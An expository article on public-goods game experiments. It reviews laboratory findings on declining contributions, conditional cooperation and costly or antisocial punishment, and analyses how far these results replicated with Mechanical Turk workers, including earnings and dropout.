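# Cooperation and Punishment in Public-Goods Experiments: Do Laboratory Findings Replicate Online?

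## The public-goods game and the two laboratory findings

A public-goods game is an experiment on how people contribute to something their whole group will share. Each member of a small group receives points, which the experimenter later exchanges for money, and decides how many to keep and how many to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the members, including any who put in nothing. The group earns most when everyone contributes everything, but each member individually earns most by contributing nothing. Economists and psychologists use the game as a simple model of taxpaying, teamwork, recycling and other situations where people can benefit from others' contributions without contributing themselves, which economists call free riding.

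Two findings from university laboratories made the game a standard tool. Players tend to contribute fairly generously at first, then less and less over the rounds. When they can pay to reduce one another's earnings, many spend their own money to punish free riders, and contributions rise again. The players in the founding experiments were students at computers in a university room. Researchers now recruit many participants over the internet, and nobody can tell from the laboratory results alone whether the same things will happen online.

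### What each player earns

In a widely used version, four players each receive 20 points per round and the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6. A point in the pot becomes 1.6 points, and each of the four players gets 0.4 of a point back. That 0.4 is the marginal per capita return, or MPCR: the multiplier divided by the group size. If player *i* contributes *g*ᵢ points, then

earnings of player *i* = 20 − *g*ᵢ + 0.4 × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + *g*₄)

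A player who contributes one point gets 0.4 back, and so loses 0.6 whatever the others do. The three other players gain 0.4 each, or 1.2 in total. The same conflict between individual and group interest arises in any game where the MPCR is below 1 but the MPCR times the group size is above 1.

If nobody contributes, each player ends with 20 points. If everybody contributes everything, the pot holds 80 points, grows to 128 and returns 32 to each player. If one player keeps all 20 points while the other three contribute everything, the pot holds 60, grows to 96 and returns 24 to each player. The free rider also has the 20 points kept, for a total of 44. Compared with full contribution by everyone, the free rider gains 12 points and each of the others loses 8.

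Playing several rounds does not change the prediction for people who care only about money, provided they know when the game ends and know that the others also care only about money. In the last round nobody has a reason to contribute. Contributing in the second-to-last round therefore can't encourage later cooperation, so nobody has a reason to contribute then either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

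Costly punishment adds a second stage to each round, in which players see what everyone contributed and can buy "deduction points" against one another. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) used a price that many later experimenters have kept: each deduction point costs the punisher 1 point and takes 3 from the target. Four deduction points take 12, which cancels the gain from free riding and brings the free rider down from 44 to 32. Three would leave the free rider with 35, still more than the 32 earned by contributing.

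If one contributor buys all four deduction points, that contributor ends the round with 20, the same as if nobody had contributed, while the other two contributors keep their 24. The group's total drops from 116 to 100. Punishment raises earnings only if it changes what the free rider does next. If the free rider contributes everything in the following round, each of the other three earns 32 instead of 24, a gain of 8, although only the punisher spent 4 to bring it about.

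Punishment is itself a public good, because the punisher pays for it and the whole group benefits, so each player does best by leaving it to others. Theorists call this the second-order free-rider problem. The problem is worse when groups change every round, because the benefit then goes to the free rider's next group and the punisher gets almost none of it. A player who cared only about money would never punish a stranger, and because everyone would know this, the threat of punishment would not deter free riding.

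### Punishment against decay

The decay of contributions was already well known when Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether punishment could stop it. They cite a survey by Fehr and the economist Klaus Schmidt of twelve earlier experiments. Players in those experiments contributed an average of 40 to 60 percent of their points in the first rounds, but 73 percent of the 1,042 players contributed nothing in the final round.

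Fehr and Gächter brought 112 students, from any field except economics, into a laboratory at the University of Zurich. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and some played the punishment rounds first while others played them last. Each player received 20 points per round, and the MPCR was 0.4. Forty of the students stayed in the same group of four throughout. The other 72 changed groups at random after every round, with less than a 0.05 percent chance of meeting the same three people again in the next round. The computer also shuffled the order in which it listed the other members' contributions, so that nobody could build a personal reputation even in a fixed group.

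In their experiment, both the cost and the effect of punishment varied, rather than following a fixed one-for-three ratio. Each deduction point removed 10 percent of what the target had earned in the contribution stage, so it took 4.4 points from a lone free rider who had earned 44 but only 2.4 from a contributor who had earned 24. The cost to the punisher rose steeply, from 2 points for two deduction points against the same person to 9 for five and 30 for ten. Comparisons with later experiments should take this into account, since punishment there differs in both cost and effect.

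The average contributions, out of 20, were as follows.

| | All ten rounds, no punishment | All ten rounds, punishment | Final round, no punishment | Final round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing groups | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Each of the ten fixed groups contributed 1.5 to 4.3 times as much with punishment as without it. In one group, each of the four members contributed nothing in the last round without punishment and all 20 points in the last round with it. The changing groups never settled on a common standard. Their contributions in the final punishment round varied widely, and only 14 percent of players chose the most popular amount, 15 points.

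In the sessions that began without punishment, contributions jumped in the first round after it became available, before players had seen any deduction points, so the threat alone was enough to raise them. Players did punish low contributors. In the fixed groups, each point by which a player fell short of the others' average drew about 0.42 extra deduction points, compared with about 0.24 in the changing groups. Contributing more than the average had no significant effect on the deductions a player received.

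At typical earnings, each deduction point took away roughly 3 points. A player who held back one point therefore gained 0.6 points but lost about 1.25 to deductions in a fixed group and about 0.7 in a changing one. Free riding left players clearly worse off in the fixed groups and only slightly worse off in the changing ones, which fits with the larger rise in contributions when groups stayed together.

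Players usually responded to punishment by contributing more. In the fixed groups, Fehr and Gächter counted 125 cases in which a player who had held something back received deduction points. In 89 percent of these cases, the player contributed more in the next round, by 4.6 points on average. In the changing groups, the player contributed more in 78 percent of 368 cases.

In the early rounds, subjects punished each other often, and groups earned less than in the game without punishment. The fixed groups came out ahead from the fourth round onward and earned roughly 20 percent more by the end. The changing groups came out ahead only in the last two rounds, with a gain of about 10 percent in the final one. If Fehr and Gächter had stopped after three rounds, they would have concluded that punishment raises contributions but lowers earnings.

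One flaw in the comparison is that players saw each person's contribution in the punishment condition but only the group total in the condition without punishment. Contributions may have risen because they were visible, not because of the punishment. In an earlier working paper also called *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) mention two extra sessions without punishment in which players did see individual contributions. These players contributed no more than those who saw only the group total.

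In 2002 Fehr and Gächter published another experiment, in which punishers paid a fixed rate of one unit for every three they took from another player. Cooperation again rose from trial to trial when players could punish and fell when they could not, according to the summary in a textbook figure, Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*. "Altruistic punishment" is the usual name for paying to punish a free rider without expecting anything in return. Behavior in the changing groups of the 2000 experiment is good evidence that people do this, because punishers there had practically no chance of profiting if the free rider later contributed more.

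### Conditional cooperators, and how they produce decay

To explain the decay, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, looked for conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others contribute more. The decay doesn't fit people who care only about money, who would contribute nothing from the start, or people who simply enjoy giving, who would have no reason to stop.

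Such people are hard to identify in an ordinary repeated game, because someone who gives more when others do might be acting out of fairness or trying to keep a profitable arrangement going. The experimenter also sees only how people respond to what the others happened to contribute. Fischbacher and colleagues used the strategy method, in which players state their response to every possible situation in advance. Each player filled in a 21-row table, stating how much they would contribute for each average contribution the other three might make, from 0 to 20. Each player also made a single ordinary contribution without knowing anything about the others. The group played only once, so nobody had a reputation to protect.

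The tables counted for real money. A throw of a four-sided die selected one member of each group, whose table set his or her contribution, while the other three gave their ordinary contributions. Suppose those three gave 4, 6 and 8 points. Their average is 6, so the experimenter looks up row 6 in the fourth member's table and finds a 5, which brings the pot to 23. Any row might be the one that counts, so players have a reason to fill in each of them honestly. A player who wants only money should write 21 zeros, because each point contributed loses the player 0.6 points in every row.

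Of the 44 Zurich students who took part, 13 were free riders, who wrote zero for all 21 entries, and 22 were conditional cooperators. Six raised their contributions as the others gave more, up to about 10, and then lowered them. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Forty-four people is a small sample, but *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) found a similar mix among 140 people, with 55 percent conditional cooperators and 23 percent free riders.

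Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators filled in their tables to match the others' contributions exactly. Most of the rest entered slightly smaller amounts, and only about 12 percent of all the conditional cooperators' entries were higher than what the others gave.

This can produce decay in two ways, one of which requires a free rider. Suppose a group has one free rider and three people who match the average of what they saw the others give in the previous round. If those three start at 12 points, each sees two people giving 12 and one giving nothing, an average of 8, and contributes 8 in the next round. Their contributions then fall to 5.3 and 3.6 in the following rounds, although nobody has become more selfish.

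The other way needs no free rider at all. Fischbacher and Gächter fitted a straight line through the tables of their 140 players, and it came out as

own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × the average contribution of the others

Suppose that everyone follows this rule and expects the others to repeat what they did last time. If they start at 8 points, the average for Fischbacher and Gächter's real players, the rule gives 4.4 in the second round, then 2.8, 2.1 and 1.9, and levels off at about 1.7. Real contributions fell more slowly, partly because players didn't fully revise their expectations. A player's belief about the others was roughly a weighted average of the previous belief (weight 0.57) and what the others had just done (weight 0.42), so someone who had expected 8 and then saw 4.4 would expect about 6.5 the next time. This slow revision delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. When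 Fischbacher and Gächter simulated players who matched their expectations perfectly, contributions stayed where they had started, which suggests that under-matching causes most of the decline.

Fischbacher and Gächter object to the simpler explanation that players take a few rounds to work out that free riding earns them more. They point out that in a 1988 experiment by the economist James Andreoni, cooperation recovered when the game restarted. Players who had merely learned a better strategy would have had no reason to abandon it.

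Conditional cooperation also helps explain why punishment has such a large effect. Without punishment, players can retaliate against a free rider only by contributing less. But each point they withhold takes 0.4 points from each of the other three members, including those who cooperate, and they respond by contributing less themselves. Deduction points let a player punish one person while continuing to contribute. If potential free riders then contribute, conditional cooperators have a reason to keep contributing too.

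It is unclear how much of this reflects what people actually want. In *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games?*, Katuščák and Miklánek (2020) had players fill in contribution tables under conditions that removed one possible motive after another. In the last condition, the rows of the table referred to the average of three random numbers, unrelated to the other members' contributions. Players still gave more in the rows with higher numbers. Based on how steeply contributions rose with the numbers in the table, Katuščák and Miklánek attribute about two thirds of conditional cooperation to remaining factors such as confusion about the rules and anchoring, the habit of letting an irrelevant number sway a decision. They attribute a quarter to a dislike of unequal earnings, a tenth to conformity, and almost none to returning kindness for kindness, which is probably how most people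 would explain it.

Their game had an MPCR of 0.75, and the proportions might well be different at 0.4. Still, the result makes replications harder to interpret, because an experimenter who finds the same share of conditional cooperators in a new population may have replicated a misunderstanding that both populations share. The explanation of the decline can survive, since contributions fall in any group of people who under-match, whatever their reasons.

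### When players punish the cooperators

Herrmann and colleagues ran the game from the early punishment experiments with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Their results contradicted the impression those experiments had left, that punishment reliably helps. The students were similar in age and mostly middle class. They played in fixed groups of four, ten rounds without punishment and ten rounds with it, at the one-for-three price. Here are the average contributions in half of the cities.

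| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Contributions were higher with punishment in 11 of the 16 cities, and the difference was at least weakly significant in each. In the other five, contributions did not change significantly. The other laboratory finding, that contributions decline over the rounds without punishment, was much more consistent and appeared in almost every city.

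The problem in cities like Athens and Muscat was antisocial punishment, which means punishing someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. Students in every city punished free riders, and the cities differed only weakly in how harshly they did so, but they differed greatly in how often students punished cooperators. Boston had very little antisocial punishment, while in some cities players punished high contributors as harshly as low ones. When punishment was possible, students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

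Punishing cooperators is destructive because it weakens the incentive to contribute. A player gains 0.6 points by holding back one point and loses 3 points for each deduction point received. Free riding therefore stops being profitable once each point held back brings at least 0.2 more deduction points than contributing it would have. If cooperators can expect the same punishment as free riders, the punishment gives no one a reason to contribute, and the group still loses 4 points for every deduction point.

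Revenge is probably a large part of the motive for antisocial punishment. Across the cities as a whole, players who had received more punishment in one round handed out more antisocial punishment in the next. They could not see who had punished them, but they had good reason to suspect the high contributors. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the label also covers some less hostile behavior. If two players contribute 2 points each and one punishes the other, this counts as antisocial, though the punisher may be trying to raise the whole group's contributions. They also found more antisocial punishment in countries with a weaker rule of law and weaker norms against behavior such as tax evasion and fare dodging. This correlation is based on a small number of countries and cannot show what causes what.

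### What changes when the game moves online

The 16-city experiment used the same game with different participants in each city, and that was enough to make the effect of punishment large in one city and undetectable in another. Running the game online also changes the participants, along with several other conditions.

The best-known source of online participants is Amazon Mechanical Turk, or MTurk, a market for small paid tasks. Most are short jobs that computers have traditionally done badly, such as processing images, but researchers also post surveys and experiments. Workers browse brief descriptions of the tasks, which include the expected time and minimum pay, and accept those that look worthwhile. Arechar, Gächter and Molleman (2017), in *Conducting interactive experiments online*, put the active pool at more than 500,000 workers at the time. Prolific is an online platform built specifically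 for recruiting research participants.

Laboratory and online experiments differ in three separate ways. The first is the *setting*, or where people take part. In a laboratory, they sit in a quiet room, can ask the experimenter questions, and rarely leave early. At home, they have many distractions and nobody to ask, and some leave halfway through, which can spoil the game for the rest of their group.

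The *sample* is the group of people who take part. Laboratories usually recruit students, and new ones who have never seen a public-goods game arrive each autumn. Arechar and colleagues point out that many MTurk workers have taken part in many academic studies. Researchers may have deceived some of them, and a worker with that history may not believe that the other three players exist.

The *stakes* are what the points are worth. Arechar and colleagues paid two cents a point in the laboratory and one cent on MTurk, with flat participation fees of $10 and $1. The 12 points that a lone free rider gains were therefore worth 24 cents to a student and 12 cents to a worker. These payments followed the usual rates in each place, but they meant that the two versions differed in stakes as well as in setting and sample.

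If online players contribute more than students do, the online setting may not be the cause. The online players might be older, more practiced, or less tempted by 12 cents. Identical results would not rule out these influences, because two of them could have opposite effects that cancel out. To isolate the effect of the setting, an experimenter would have to take people from a single sample, offer them all the same pay, and randomly assign them to play in the laboratory or at home.

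Whether a replication counts as successful also depends on the criterion, because an online experiment can reproduce the direction of a laboratory result but miss its size by a wide margin. Punishment in Zurich's fixed groups raised contributions by 9.5 points per player per round. Each contributed point adds 0.6 to the group's total earnings, so this increase gains a group of four 22.8 points per round. At the one-for-three price, where a deduction point destroys 4 points in all, that gain would offset between five and six deduction points per round.

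An online experiment might find that punishment raises contributions by only 2 points per player. With enough groups, the increase would be statistically significant, and the researchers could fairly report that punishment promotes cooperation online as it does in the laboratory. But the group would gain only 4.8 points per round from the higher contributions. If players assigned even two deduction points in a round, the cost would exceed that gain, and they would have been better off without the power to punish.

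## The same experiment in the laboratory and on Mechanical Turk

Arechar and colleagues ran the game from the 16-city experiment twice in the United States, once with people in university laboratories and once with MTurk workers at their own computers. In both samples, contributions fell over the rounds and rose when punishment became available. But the MTurk workers contributed 50% more than the laboratory participants when nobody could punish, and they punished less than half as often.

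### Design

The laboratory participants were 72 people at Harvard and Yale, in 18 groups of four. Arechar and colleagues excluded every online group that lost a member, leaving 248 workers in 62 groups. Everyone stayed in the same group for ten rounds without punishment and then ten with it. The points and the cost of punishment were the same as in the 16 cities. A player could assign up to ten deduction points to each of the other group members. Players knew from the start that the session had two parts, but learned about punishment only after the first part ended.

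Both groups of participants read the same instructions on the same screens, in a web browser, and had to answer comprehension questions before they could play. Arechar and colleagues report in an earlier working-paper version that laboratory participants made an average of 4.68 wrong attempts at the first six questions, while the workers made 4.46. So the workers seem to have understood the rules about as well as the laboratory participants, even with no experimenter in the room to help them. Sessions took 28 minutes on average in both settings.

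The participants were less alike. The workers were 31.5 years old on average, and the laboratory participants were 25.2. Women made up 38 percent of the workers and 42 percent of the laboratory participants. Arechar and colleagues accepted only workers in the United States who had at least 90 percent of their past tasks approved.

Pay differed most, averaging $20.02 in the laboratory and $6.69 on MTurk. Each point was worth half as much to a worker, but the flat fee was $10 in the laboratory and only $1 on MTurk. Earnings from the game therefore made up about half of a laboratory participant's pay and 85 percent of a worker's, so it isn't obvious which sample had more at stake.

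### Contributions

These are the average contributions, out of 20.

| | Laboratory | MTurk |
|---|---|---|
| First round without punishment | 11.04 | 15.00 |
| Last round without punishment | 4.63 | 7.85 |
| All ten rounds without punishment | 8.30 | 12.52 |
| First round with punishment | 12.94 | 16.15 |
| All ten rounds with punishment | 16.26 | 17.15 |

Without punishment, contributions fell by 6.4 points in the laboratory and 7.2 points on MTurk between the first round and the tenth. To compare the rates of decline, Arechar and colleagues used a Tobit regression, which accounts for players who already give nothing and so cannot give less. The estimated decline was 0.90 points per round in the laboratory and 1.07 on MTurk, and the difference was not significant.

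That doesn't establish that the rates of decline were equal, because the estimates are rough with only 18 laboratory groups. Going by their standard errors, the decline on MTurk could have been anywhere from half a point per round slower than in the laboratory to almost a full point faster. Contributions clearly declined in both places.

Contributions rose by 8.31 points in the laboratory and 8.30 on MTurk between the tenth and eleventh rounds, when punishment became available. As in Zurich, the increase came before anyone had received a deduction point. Contributions then stayed high in both samples until the last round, when they fell by about a point.

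Averaged over ten rounds, punishment raised contributions much more in the laboratory than on MTurk. Contributions nearly doubled in the laboratory, rising by 7.96 points, while on MTurk they rose by 4.63 points, or 37 percent. But participants could contribute at most 20 points, and without punishment the MTurk workers were already much closer to that limit. They fell 7.48 points short of it, compared with 11.70 points in the laboratory. Punishment closed 62 percent of this gap on MTurk and 68 percent in the laboratory. By this measure, it was about equally effective in the two samples, and the limit may explain more of the smaller gain online than any difference between the participants.

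The ceiling also narrowed the difference between the two samples. When players could punish, the workers contributed only 0.89 points more than the laboratory participants. Arechar and colleagues call this difference significant based on a test that ranks the groups by their average contribution, but it is not significant in their regressions, so it is best treated as doubtful. The 4.2-point difference without punishment is significant by either method.

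### Did players follow one another?

Arechar and colleagues also tested whether players in the rounds without punishment reacted to what the others had done. They predicted each player's contribution from the average that the other three had given in the previous round. For each extra point in that average, a player's contribution rose by 0.953 points in the laboratory and by 1.043 points on MTurk, and the difference was again not significant. The MTurk figure would have been close to zero if the workers had been clicking at random, so this is decent evidence that they were paying attention.

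It is weaker evidence of conditional cooperation. If each member of one group gave 15 points in every round and each member of another gave 5, a regression across the two groups would give a slope of exactly 1 even if no player was reacting to the others, because players would be grouped with people who give the same amount as they do.

Problems arise even within a single group. The others' last contributions are partly a response to the player's earlier ones, so influence runs both ways. A selfish player may also match the others just to keep them contributing, as in any repeated game.

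The contribution tables that Fischbacher and colleagues used in Zurich avoid all these problems, because they record how the same person would react to generous and stingy partners in a game played only once. They also separate free riders from conditional cooperators, whereas the regression gives only one average slope for everybody.

The slope depends heavily on the choice of model. In an appendix, Arechar and colleagues refitted the regression to the pooled samples, using a model that allows for lasting differences between individuals and between groups. The slope fell from 1.03 to 0.46. Some of the drop probably comes from other differences between the models, since the Tobit regression corrects for the floor at zero and so tends to produce larger estimates. Still, 0.46 is close to the 0.425 that Fischbacher and Gächter got from their 140 contribution tables, and far below one-for-one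 matching.

The two models also imply different reasons for the workers' higher contributions. Workers contributed 4.0 points more than laboratory participants in the first round and 3.2 points more in the tenth. If players match one another almost point for point, the first-round difference is enough to explain the later one, because players keep matching what others gave in the round before. The Tobit regression is consistent with this explanation. Once it controls for the others' last contributions, the remaining difference between workers and laboratory participants is only 0.8 points and not significant.

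If players match only about half of a difference in their partners' contributions, the workers' four-point lead should have nearly disappeared within a few rounds, so something else must have kept their contributions up. Consistent with this, in the second model, workers gave 2.3 points more than laboratory participants who had seen the same behavior from their partners. Contribution tables from both samples could have shown which account is right, but neither group filled them in.

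### Who punished, and whom

In each round of the second part, a player could punish each of the three other group members. Laboratory participants used 16.7 percent of these opportunities and MTurk workers used 7.2 percent. The punishments were about equally harsh, averaging 3.88 deduction points in the laboratory and 4.15 on MTurk. Either amount is roughly enough to cancel a lone free rider's gain.

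Workers on MTurk punished less often partly because they less often faced someone who had contributed less than they had. This happened in 12 percent of cases on MTurk (900 of 7,440), compared with 17 percent in the laboratory (370 of 2,160).

That is only part of the explanation. Arechar and colleagues also compared laboratory participants and workers when the contributions on both sides and the punishment received in the previous round were the same. The odds that a worker would punish were still about 38 percent of the odds for a laboratory participant. Workers punished lower contributors less than laboratory participants did, and the difference was even larger for antisocial punishment.

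Players in both samples mostly punished people who had contributed less than they had, and did so more often and more severely as the difference grew. Fehr and Gächter had found much the same in Zurich. Each additional point a player contributed reduced that player's odds of being punished by about 17 percent in the laboratory and 19 percent on MTurk.

Both samples also showed the signs of revenge seen in the 16 cities. Players who had just received more punishment were more likely to punish someone who had contributed at least as much as they had, but no more likely to punish someone who had contributed less.

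In the last round, laboratory participants became less likely to punish than the trend in earlier rounds would predict, and workers became more likely, although both changes are only weakly significant. The workers' punishment also became significantly more severe overall.

The appendix tables show that the difference between the two samples comes from antisocial punishment. In the last round, it was about 8 percentage points less likely than expected in the laboratory and about 2 points more likely than expected on MTurk. The punishment of lower contributors hardly changed in either sample.

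In the last round, punishing can no longer change what anyone does next, and nobody can retaliate. Perhaps the laboratory participants cared more about influencing what others did next, and the workers cared more about avoiding retaliation. This is a guess, and Arechar and colleagues offer no explanation. The laboratory result comes from a single round with 18 groups, so it would be unwise to rely on it much until someone replicates it.

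### Did punishment pay?

Arechar and colleagues show that MTurk workers earned more per round with punishment than laboratory participants did, averaging 26.91 points compared with 22.64. They do not compare these figures with earnings in the rounds without punishment. That comparison would show whether the groups gained from being able to punish.

Anyone can work out the missing figures from the average contributions. Each contributed point adds 0.6 to the group's total earnings, so

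average earnings before any deductions = 20 + 0.6 × average contribution

In the laboratory rounds without punishment, this comes to 20 + 0.6 × 8.30, or 24.98 points. The table applies the same formula to the other conditions. The amount lost to punishment is the difference between the formula's result and the figure Arechar and colleagues report.

| Points per player per round | Laboratory | MTurk |
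|---|---|---|
| Without punishment | 24.98 | 27.51 |
| With punishment, before deductions | 29.76 | 30.29 |
| Lost to punishment | 7.12 | 3.38 |
| With punishment, after deductions (reported) | 22.64 | 26.91 |

Punishment raised contributions in both samples but lowered average earnings. In the laboratory, the extra contributions were worth 4.78 points per player per round, but punishing and being punished cost 7.12. On MTurk, the extra contributions were worth 2.78 points and the punishment cost 3.38. This left laboratory participants 2.34 points (9 percent) worse off per round and MTurk workers 0.60 points (2 percent) worse off. Over ten rounds, the loss was 47 cents for a laboratory participant and 6 cents for a worker.

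The losses in the table roughly match the punishment figures. With three chances per round, a laboratory participant assigned an average of 1.9 deduction points per round and a worker 0.9. Each deduction point destroys 4 points in all, so the expected losses are 7.8 and 3.6 points per player. The actual losses were slightly smaller, probably because the rules limited them. A player whose earnings for a round fell below zero lost only what they had spent on punishing others.

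The dollar payments are a second check. Excluding flat fees, the average laboratory participant received $10.02, or 501 points, and the average worker $5.69, or 569 points. The earnings in the table add up to 476 and 544 points over the twenty rounds. Both totals are 25 points below the amount paid, which suggests that each player received a fixed bonus of 25 points. This bonus would not depend on anyone's contributions or punishment, so it would not affect the comparison.

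These comparisons use averages, without a significance test. The difference on MTurk is small enough that it could be due to chance. Arechar and colleagues published their data with the paper, so the test would be easy to run.

Ten rounds may also be too few to judge punishment by. Players punished less as the game went on, so a short game includes most of the cost of punishment but only some of the benefit. The fixed groups in Zurich were worse off at first but better off from the fourth round onward. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) cite Gächter and others (2008), who found that punishment does more good in longer games.

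Rockenbach and Wolff doubt that this carries over to life outside the laboratory, where punishment can do lasting damage. They give the example of a band of hunters that punishes one of its members and so catches less prey the next day. Everyone then eats less, which weakens the band further. Punishment could not have this lasting effect in the game that Arechar and colleagues ran, because each player started every round with a fresh 20 points. Their game was a favorable setting for punishment in this respect, but groups still earned less on average with punishment than without it.

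Whether punishment raised earnings also depends on what the groups would have done without it. By the tenth round without punishment, contributions had fallen so far that players were earning 22.78 points in the laboratory and 24.71 on MTurk. If groups would have carried on at that level for another ten rounds, punishment raised the MTurk workers' earnings by 2.2 points per round and left the laboratory participants' earnings about the same. If they would have started a new game, with generous contributions again at first, punishment lowered earnings in both samples. We can't tell from the experiment which comparison is right, because every group played the two parts in the same order.

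### The fixed order

The order also affects how to interpret the jump in contributions, because a restart alone can raise them for a while, as it did in Andreoni's 1988 experiment. Andreoni and Croson compare that experiment with a similar one from 1996, which also had an unexpected restart after ten rounds. The two experiments had conflicting results on whether people contribute more in fixed groups or in changing ones, but in both, the restart had a bigger effect in fixed groups, which Arechar and colleagues also used.

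Their players knew that a second part was coming, so the restart was less of a surprise. But they still stopped, read new instructions and started over with the same partners, and this alone could have produced some of the 8.3-point jump. The restart is much less likely to explain the next nine rounds, because contributions stayed high, whereas in restarted games without punishment they soon begin to fall again.

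An experimenter could measure the restart effect directly by having some groups play a second set of ten rounds without punishment. Another option is to have half of the groups play the punishment rounds first, as some of the Zurich participants did. Without either, nobody can tell how much of the increase on MTurk came from punishment and how much from restarting the game. The same is true of the laboratory half of the experiment, although there the Zurich results help to separate the two effects.

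The comparison between the two samples is more reliable because both played in the same order. The order could distort this comparison only if a restart affects workers and laboratory participants differently.

### How close was the match?

Arechar and colleagues conclude that the basic patterns of cooperation and punishment are "largely replicable online." This is a fair description of the direction of the effects, with the odd last round as the only real exception, but it overstates how well their sizes replicate.

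In 16 cities around the world, Herrmann and colleagues found that average contributions without punishment ranged from 4.9 points in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen, a spread of 6.6 points. The workers and the laboratory participants differed by 4.2 points, nearly two thirds of that spread, even though both groups were in the United States.

In an appendix to the working paper, Arechar and colleagues rank their own samples among the 16 cities. Without punishment, the workers contributed more than the students in any of the cities. With punishment, their contributions ranked third, and they punished less often than participants in any other sample. The laboratory participants' contributions, by contrast, were not far from those of the Boston students, who had contributed 9.3 points without punishment and 18.0 with it.

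Researchers would reach the same conclusion from either sample about whether punishment raises contributions. But they would get very different estimates of how often people punish and how much they contribute without punishment, and would have no way to tell which estimates apply to people in general.

Age explains little of the difference. In the working paper's regression for first-round contributions, each additional year of age adds 0.104 points. The workers were 6.3 years older on average, which accounts for about 0.7 of the 4.0-point gap between the samples in that round, or roughly a sixth. Being an MTurk worker adds another 3.1 points.

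The published version replaces these figures with 0.132 for age and 0.182 for being a worker, at the same significance levels. These look like standardized coefficients, which measure effects in standard deviations rather than in points. A reader who took them for points would conclude that the workers gave only a fifth of a point more than laboratory participants of the same age.

Other personal characteristics don't explain the difference between the samples either. When Arechar and colleagues took account of age, sex, siblings, club membership and whether people had grown up abroad, the difference over all ten rounds did not shrink. Women contributed somewhat more than men when there was no punishment, but slightly fewer of the workers were women, which would make the workers' contributions lower rather than higher.

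Arechar and colleagues point out that several earlier studies had found college students less cooperative than other adults. If so, the workers were more generous because of who they were rather than because they played online. But their anonymity, their past participation in studies and the lower value of each point could also have contributed.

The stakes do not easily explain why punishment was rarer online. A deduction point cost an MTurk worker one cent and a laboratory participant two, yet the workers punished less. But the workers depended on the game for most of their pay, so a cent may have mattered more to them. Because the experiment changed the setting, the sample and the stakes all at once, it cannot separate their effects. Arechar and colleagues suggest having university students play online and inviting MTurk workers into the laboratory.

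## Who dropped out of the Mechanical Turk sessions, and when

Arechar and colleagues excluded almost as many groups of MTurk workers from their main results as they kept, because someone had dropped out of each excluded group. If those groups played differently, the MTurk figures describe only groups that nobody left. Arechar and colleagues call dropout the most severe problem for live online experiments, but conclude that it did no harm in theirs.

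### From the advertisement to the first round

Each of the 24 online sessions began with an advertisement on MTurk. It promised that groups would consist of real people recruited there, but it did not mention a public-goods game, so that workers wouldn't choose the task for its topic. Workers had 20 minutes to sign up and 45 minutes to finish. In a typical session with 100 places, the first 50 people entered within five minutes. When people enter more slowly, they have to wait longer for partners.

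The experiment ran on LIONESS, software that Arechar and colleagues had written for live online experiments. LIONESS blocked any internet address that had already connected, which made it harder for one person to play two members of the same group.

Workers then read the instructions and answered the comprehension questions. Some quit before reaching the questions, but Arechar and colleagues do not report how many. Their other figures imply that about 26 people per session reached the questions, so if most sessions filled up like the typical one, around half of those who entered quit before finishing the instructions. Of those who reached the questions, 83.2 percent answered them correctly.

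Workers who passed the questions waited in a "lobby," where the screen showed a countdown and how many more players they needed. As soon as enough people were waiting, the software put them into a group and started the game. If the countdown ran out first, a worker could wait two more minutes or leave with the $1 participation fee. Of the workers who passed, 89 percent found a group.

Grouping people in order of arrival could put fast readers together. Giamattei, Yahosseini and colleagues (2020) acknowledge this concern in *LIONESS Lab*, which describes a later version of the software, but they expect the effect to be limited because workers enter at different times. A slow reader who started early may meet a fast one who started late.

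Once the game began, on-screen timers kept it moving. Workers knew they would be removed without pay if they failed to decide in time, and the software counted anyone inactive for 20 seconds as a dropout. Dropouts therefore include people who quit in annoyance, wandered off, or lost their connection for half a minute.

Leaving was expensive by MTurk standards. A worker who left just before round 11 gave up the $1 fee and about $2.75 in winnings, based on average earnings in the groups that lost no members.

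The software notified the remaining members when someone left, and they continued as a smaller group. This way everyone kept responding to real people, and nobody lost the chance to earn because of a partner's bad connection. Giamattei and colleagues add that disappointed workers can quickly damage an experimenter's reputation on these platforms.

Each departure changed the game because the multiplier stayed at 1.6 while the group shrank. The marginal per-capita return (MPCR) is 0.4 in a group of four, 0.53 in a group of three and 0.8 in a pair. A player who contributes a point therefore loses only 0.2 points in a pair, compared with 0.6 in a group of four. A player left alone gets back 1.6 points for each one contributed and so has no reason to hold back. Arechar and colleagues had good reason to exclude groups that lost members from a comparison with four-person laboratory groups.

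### What 18 percent dropout costs

After the game started, 84 players (18 percent) dropped out, and only 53 percent of the groups finished with all four members. One can estimate the number of people at each stage from these figures.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Reached the comprehension questions | about 633 |
| Solved them | about 527 |
| Found a group and began the game | about 467 |
| Stayed until their group's game ended | about 383 |
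| Stayed in a group that kept all four members | 248 |

About 467 people started, in about 117 groups. Sixty-two groups kept all their members, and about 55 lost at least one. Those 55 groups began with about 219 people, of whom 84 left. The other 135 or so stayed but were excluded from the main analysis because a partner had left. Fewer than one in five players dropped out, but the main analysis left out 47 percent of those who started.

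More groups would have lost a member if players had left independently of one another. If each player had an 18 percent chance of leaving, a group of four would stay whole with probability 0.82⁴, or 45 percent. At that rate, about 53 of the 117 groups would have stayed whole, nine fewer than actually did.

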